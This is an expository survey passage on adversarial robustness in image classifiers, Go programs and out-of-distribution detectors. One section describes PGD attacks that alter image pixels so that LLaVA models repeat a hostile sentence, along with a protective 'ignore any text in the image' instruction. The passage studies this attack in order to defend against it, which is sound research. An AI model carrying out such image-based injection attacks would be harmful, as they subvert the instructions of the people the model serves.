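A simpler option is to combine adversarial training with heavy image editing such as PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other patterned pictures. Kaufmann and colleagues found that PixMix alone gave a UA2 of only 15.0% on CIFAR-10, but adding it to ℓ∞ training raised both robustness and clean accuracy. In the table of their results, the networks and training code differ somewhat between the groups of rows, so each method is best compared with the baseline just above it.

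| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated noise (Madaan, Shin and Hwang) | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ at 8/255, with TRADES | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ℓ2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Perceptual with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

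The case for perceptual training is weaker than it first looks. In the table, its accuracy on attacked images is 1.2 points higher than that of ℓ2 training, though elsewhere the paper gives the best norm-based score as 22.6%, which would make the gain 3.6 points. Variation regularisation adds another 3.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points. An ordinary network has 88.7% clean accuracy on the same 100 classes, so the most robust of these methods is almost 20 points less accurate on clean images and still fails on 70% of attacked ones.

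Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used latent adversarial training, which alters the activations in a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Many different changes to an image may have similar effects deeper in the network, so training against one change in the hidden layer could also protect against attacks that nobody has thought of. The risk is that the network learns to resist changes that no real image would produce.

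### Go programs and attackers who keep searching

ImageNet-UA has a fixed list of attacks, but a determined attacker would study a new defence and search for an attack that beats it. The best-documented example comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a large convolutional network with a search through possible moves and plays far better than any human. Earlier research had found an adversary that beat it in almost every game by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. The adversary otherwise plays so poorly that amateurs can beat it.

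Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against this "cyclic" attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new adversaries against each defence by having them play a frozen copy of the defended program. The adversaries had access to the network's recommendations in any position, but not to its weights or gradients.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, starting a small share of the training games from positions that showed the attack. The retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary, and it won about two thirds of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used much more search than it needs for superhuman play. The developer then added examples of the new attacks, but another cyclic adversary won more than half its games against the May 2024 version, even when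 KataGo searched very deeply. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won about nine games in ten at moderate search but did worse when KataGo searched deeply.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training the adversary for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won about 80% of its games against it at moderate search. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the program.

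The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether the weakness came from convolutional filters processing the board in small regions. The transformer lost more than three quarters of its games to an adapted cyclic attack. It even lost a few to the original adversary, which had trained only against a convolutional network. Convolution is therefore not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the training games, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the kind of positions the attack creates.

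The new cyclic attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Human players find them all about equally easy to answer. The retrained networks apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger, much as the digit networks in the blind-spot experiments had learned to rely on a black background.

Go differs from image classification in that the attacker makes a long series of legal moves, and no norm limits how unusual the position can become. In other ways Go should be easier to defend, because the rules are fixed and good play doesn't have to conflict with robust play. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. The bottleneck was finding new attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much compute as the defence in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues suggest latent adversarial training as one way to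 speed up this search.

### Extra computation at the time of use

Deeper search protected KataGo much better after the nine rounds of training than before. The original adversary won 97% of its games when the undefended program examined 4,096 positions per move. Against the retrained program, the fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 positions to 4% at 4,096. But the adversary from the ninth round still won 42% of its games at 65,536 positions.

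McDonald, Lei and colleagues propose a similar pattern in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025) for models that answer questions about images. Researchers at OpenAI had reported that longer reasoning made a language model much harder to manipulate through text but helped far less against altered images. On one set of altered images, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

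McDonald and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps only if the model can still follow its instructions on attacked inputs. A model that badly misreads an image will reason at length about the wrong thing. If adversarial training has made attacked images more familiar, the model can interpret them well enough to apply an instruction such as "ignore any text in the image". They predict that extra computation helps more the more closely the training data resemble the components of the attacked input.

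One experiment compared three versions of LLaVA: one with no adversarial training, one whose image encoder had a short round of it, and one adversarially trained throughout with the ΔCLIP approach. Each model had to describe a picture that contained a hostile sentence, while PGD altered the pixels to make the model repeat that sentence. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher loss means the attack is further from succeeding.

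| Adversarial training | Without a protective instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Short round, image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Throughout | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. In a related test, repeating the instruction several times, a crude way to spend more computation, made the attacker need many more steps to break a robust model. The attacker was trying to make the model call a football a cube, and succeeded against the robust model only by making the ball in the picture look like a cube.

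McDonald and colleagues also tried a larger model that reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning alone added little robustness, but it added much more after they gave the model's image encoder a short round of adversarial training. This is the most useful result for developers, because a short round takes far less compute than adversarial training from scratch.

The evidence is still limited. The figures in the table average two runs each, and the three LLaVA models differ in their training data as well as in robustness. The attacker's loss measures only how well one PGD attack does, and a better attack might succeed. The method has no obvious equivalent for a plain image classifier, which takes no instructions and does the same amount of computation for every picture.

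## Inputs that belong to no class the network knows

When an input belongs to none of a network's classes, the best outcome is low confidence, which lets a program refuse the image or pass it to a person. Ordinary adversarial training does not directly constrain the network's response to such inputs, because its loss covers only labelled images and the changes allowed around them. Two networks with the same training loss can therefore differ on a picture of cloth, with one giving a confident answer and the other an uncertain one.

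Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, measured the confidence of CIFAR-10 networks on several kinds of unfamiliar image. Average confidence was 62% for an ordinary network and 56% for an adversarially trained one. A network that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have a confidence of 10%.

### Confidence along a ray

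Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this overconfidence has no upper limit. If an input moves away from zero in almost any direction, the network's confidence in some class eventually comes as close to 100% as one likes. The theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, convolutions, the usual kinds of pooling and the shortcut connections of a ResNet. It holds for adversarially trained weights as well as ordinary ones. The proof has three steps:

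1. While no ReLU switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The switches divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it.
2. Take an input x and follow the ray αx as α grows. The ray can't leave a region and return to it later, because the points in between would then belong to that region too. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must enter a last one and stay there.
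3. In that last region, the score of class k is αsₖ + aₖ, where the slope sₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. If class k has the largest slope, the confidence in it is

1 / ( 1 + sum over the other classes j of exp[ α(sⱼ − sₖ) + aⱼ − aₖ ] ).

Every difference sⱼ − sₖ is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical linear weights within a region, and identical weights would be very unusual in a trained network.

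For example, suppose a network has one input x, a cat score of ReLU(x − 2) and a dog score of ReLU(0.5x). In its training data, the dogs lie near x = 2 and the cats near x = 6.

| Input x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Dog score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Prediction | dog, 73% | tie, 50% | cat, 73% | cat, 95% | cat, 99.97% |

An input of 20 is far from both animals, but the network is much more confident about it than about a typical cat. Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, called the temperature. A temperature of 10 lowers the confidence at x = 20 to 69%, but the confidence at x = 200 is still 99.99%.

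Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem. They prove that one older type, the radial basis function network, gives every class nearly the same probability far from the training examples, because its scores shrink with distance from them. They describe finding a modern neural network with this property as an important open problem.

### Within the range of real pixels

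Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 and so no image can lie far along a ray. They also tested what happens within those limits. They multiplied random noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. They then cut the values back to the valid range. At that factor, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with specks of colour. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. Ordinary networks for three other datasets did about as badly.

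The CIFAR-10 network was also overconfident on less extreme, smoothed noise, with an average confidence of 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on real test images. When PGD could change each value by up to 0.3, the average rose to almost 100%, though the images still looked like noise.

So the limit on pixel values doesn't prevent overconfidence. But these experiments don't show that the theorem's mechanism causes it, since a network can be wrongly confident about a valid image for other reasons.

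### How adversarially trained networks compare

A detector gives each image a score for how familiar it looks, and the simplest score is the network's highest class probability. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.70 and 0.40. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value near zero means the detector ranks almost every pair wrongly.

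In their 2021 analysis of RobustBench networks, Croce and colleagues tested how well CIFAR-10 networks detect unfamiliar inputs, using CIFAR-100 images, house numbers and textures. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks generally detected these inputs less well than ordinary networks, while networks trained against ℓ2 attacks did about as well as ordinary ones. Extra training images could improve detection in ordinary networks, but did not bring a similar improvement in networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

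Augustin and colleagues found that detection got worse as the ℓ2 budget grew. Average AUROC was 94.2% for an ordinary network, 92.7% after adversarial training with a budget of 0.25, and 88.9% with a budget of 0.5. A network released by Mądry's group, also trained at 0.5, scored 81.8%. Most of that shortfall came from uniform random noise, on which its AUROC was 46.1%, worse than guessing.

The cause is unclear. Adversarial training may lower confidence on familiar images too, which would leave a smaller difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images for a detector to use. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-trained networks are less confident on ordinary test images than their accuracy justifies.

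### Attacks on the detector

An attacker can also target the detector. Small changes can raise an unfamiliar image's score until the detector accepts it, or lower a familiar image's score and cause a false alarm.

In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested the first kind of attack on CIFAR-10 detectors. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counted the unfamiliar images it also accepted. One of the best detectors was Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to have low confidence on a large collection of unrelated pictures. It accepted 3.66% of unfamiliar images without an attack and 99.94% under an ℓ∞ attack. Its AUROC under attack was 0.34%, so it almost always scored the attacked images as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images.

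Adversarially trained classifiers resist such attacks somewhat better, even though their training includes no unfamiliar images. Augustin and colleagues attacked unfamiliar images with ℓ2 changes of up to 1.0, twice the size used in adversarial training. The ordinary network's AUROC fell to 1.6%, while the adversarially trained network's fell to 57.4%. Some of the stability that adversarial training creates around labelled images therefore extends to unfamiliar ones, although 57.4% is still close to guessing.

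### Lowering confidence around outliers

Adversarial training can cover unfamiliar inputs directly if the training data include some. An unfamiliar image used in training is called an outlier. Hein and colleagues proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET, which minimises

average over labelled images of L(θ, x, y) + λ × average over outliers z of [ max over δ in S of C(θ, z + δ) ].

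C is the logarithm of the network's highest class probability, and λ sets how much the second part counts. For each outlier, PGD searches nearby for the point where the network is most confident, and the weight update then lowers the confidence there. PGD does not alter the labelled images.

ACET used synthetic noise as its outliers, so it needed no extra photographs. On CIFAR-10, it reduced average confidence on attacked noise from 100% to 11.2% without increasing the error on ordinary test images. Attacking the noise during training was essential, because a network trained on the same noise without the attack was still 98.5% confident on attacked noise.

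Noise was a poor substitute for real pictures. ACET raised AUROC on house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1% but brought no real gain on CIFAR-100 images, classroom scenes or ImageNet classes that CIFAR-10 lacks. Later methods therefore used real pictures as outliers, mostly from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from.

Augustin and colleagues combined the two kinds of training in RATIO, which attacks both the labelled images and the outliers. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with ACET retrained on the web pictures. Robust accuracy is measured under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and the attack on the detector allows changes of up to 1.0. The AUROC figures are averages over six sets of unfamiliar images, two of which are noise.

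| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO, budget 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 95.6% | 83.6% |
| RATIO, budget 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

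RATIO with the smaller budget matches the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 0.5, and it has better clean accuracy and much better detection. Augustin and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit may come from more training images.

The ACET network withstands attacks on 52.3% of CIFAR-10 images, although it never trained on attacked versions of them. The robustness it learned on outliers evidently carried over to the labelled images. However, the outliers came from the same web collection as CIFAR-10. The effect was weaker for an ACET network trained to classify house numbers, which have less in common with outliers from that collection, and its robust accuracy was 28.8%.

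Training with RATIO takes roughly four to six times as many passes through the network as adversarial training on the labelled images alone. It uses seven attack steps for each labelled image and 20 to 40 for each outlier, and a batch contains equal numbers of both. ACET, unlike RATIO, was unstable. A 20-step attack was often too weak to find the points of high confidence, and Augustin and colleagues never got a usable ACET network for CIFAR-100.

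### Choosing the outliers

Most web pictures look nothing like CIFAR-10 images, so a network soon learns to reject them and gains little from seeing more. ATOM, the method of Chen and colleagues, selects the useful ones to train a network with an extra output class for "unfamiliar". Before each epoch, the program draws 400,000 web pictures and ranks them by how familiar the current network rates them. It skips the most familiar eighth, which may include real CIFAR-10 objects, and trains on the next 100,000. It applies a five-step attack at 8/255 to half of each batch of these pictures.

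The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each CIFAR-10 detector wrongly accepted, averaged over six test sets.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| ACET with web pictures | 12.3% | 74.5% |
| ATOM without selection | 2.7% | 44.3% |
| ATOM without adversarial training | 1.9% | 99.9% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 20.6% |

Selection and adversarial training both matter, but selection alone gives no protection against the attack. Training took 21 hours on one GPU, compared with 17 for ACET, 5 for Outlier Exposure and 2.5 for an ordinary network.

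Chen and colleagues also prove that good outliers can partly replace familiar examples. In their simplified problem, the familiar inputs form a single round cloud in d dimensions. For one choice of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, outliers near the edge of the cloud reduce the number of familiar examples needed from about d^(3/4) to about √d. With 10,000 dimensions, and ignoring constants, the number falls from 1,000 to 100.

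ATOM protects only against attacks on inputs that belong to no known class. It doesn't attack labelled images during training, so its loss doesn't train the network to resist an attacker who makes it classify a cat as a dog or makes the detector reject a real cat.

### Outliers unlike those in training

The test images in these studies come from different datasets than the training outliers, but a large web collection contains images of almost every kind. A detector can therefore do well on a new dataset because it trained on similar pictures. The way the results vary supports this suspicion.

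RATIO did worst when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the familiar ones. A CIFAR-100 network trained with RATIO at a budget of 0.25 had an AUROC of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 81.1% for an ordinary network. An attack reduced the RATIO network's AUROC on these images to 28.9%. Under the same attack, its AUROC on uniform noise was 97.5%.

Augustin and colleagues also tested RATIO on 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs, sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs and frogs. They used all the other ImageNet classes as outliers. Under ℓ2 attacks of size up to 7, RATIO's AUROC was at least 86% on all five test sets, compared with 32% to 50% for ordinary adversarial training and zero for an ordinary network. Without an attack, its AUROC was nearly perfect on food, aircraft and cars but only 91% to 93% on flowers. This may be because ImageNet has many classes of food and vehicles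 but very few of flowers.

The choice of outliers can matter more than the method. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) retrained ATOM with food photographs from Food-101 instead of the web pictures. Without any attack, the retrained network wrongly accepted 23.6% of unfamiliar images, compared with 1.7% before. One of the six test sets was also different, but that alone could hardly explain such a large change.

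Changing the attack can be just as damaging. Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted versions of each unfamiliar image, with effects such as fog and blur, and kept the one the detector scored as most familiar. ATOM, which had not been trained on corruptions, wrongly accepted 25.3% of these images on CIFAR-10, fewer than any other detector they tested, but 93.2% on CIFAR-100.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

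Two recent methods use no outlier data. SaGD, from Li and colleagues (not the group behind *OODRobustBench*), trains adversarially on the labelled images while steering the weights towards flat parts of the loss. It then scores an image by its distance from the training images, measured in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, SaGD's AUROC averaged 94.8% over six conditions, one without an attack and five with attacks at 8/255, compared with 79.1% for the retrained ATOM. On CIFAR-100, SaGD averaged 87.6%.

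Those figures probably overstate SaGD's robustness. The attacks came from a standard toolbox and are designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer, whereas SaGD's detector relies on distances. On CIFAR-100, the detector's AUROC rose slightly, from 87.3% without an attack to 88.1% under PGD, so the attack probably didn't target the distances the detector uses.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, used PGD to attack the detection score, both raising and lowering it. Their method, ROSS, works on a network that has already been trained normally, without adversarial training. It makes 25 noisy copies of an image, takes the median of their scores, and adds a bonus if that median is high and the scores barely vary. The copies run in parallel, so checking an image took only about 1.2 times as long.

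The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 for the variant that did best at 8/255 and for the same underlying score without ROSS. Each figure is for the more damaging of the two attack directions.

| Attack budget | Without ROSS | With ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| 4/255 | 43.5% | 74.3% |
| 8/255 | 17.9% | 58.8% |

ROSS prevents the complete collapse, but at 8/255 it is only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, every variant fell below 50% at that budget. Adding more noise makes the detector harder to attack but less accurate when there is no attack. With one of the other underlying scores, increasing the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 raised AUROC under the strongest attack from 18.9% to 54.3%, but lowered it from 91.2% to 84.7% without an attack. Stoica and colleagues accept that adversarially trained detectors such as ATOM may still be better against strong attacks.

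It is hard to say how much detection under attack has improved since 2020. ATOM's original AUROC under an attack on its detector was 88.9% on CIFAR-10, but it had access to millions of web pictures. The tests of ATOM, SaGD and ROSS under attack all used small CIFAR-sized images. ROSS was also tested on ImageNet, where its AUROC was 84.2%, but only without an attack. RATIO's test on 224-pixel photographs is closer to practical use, although its network had to recognise only nine groups of animals.
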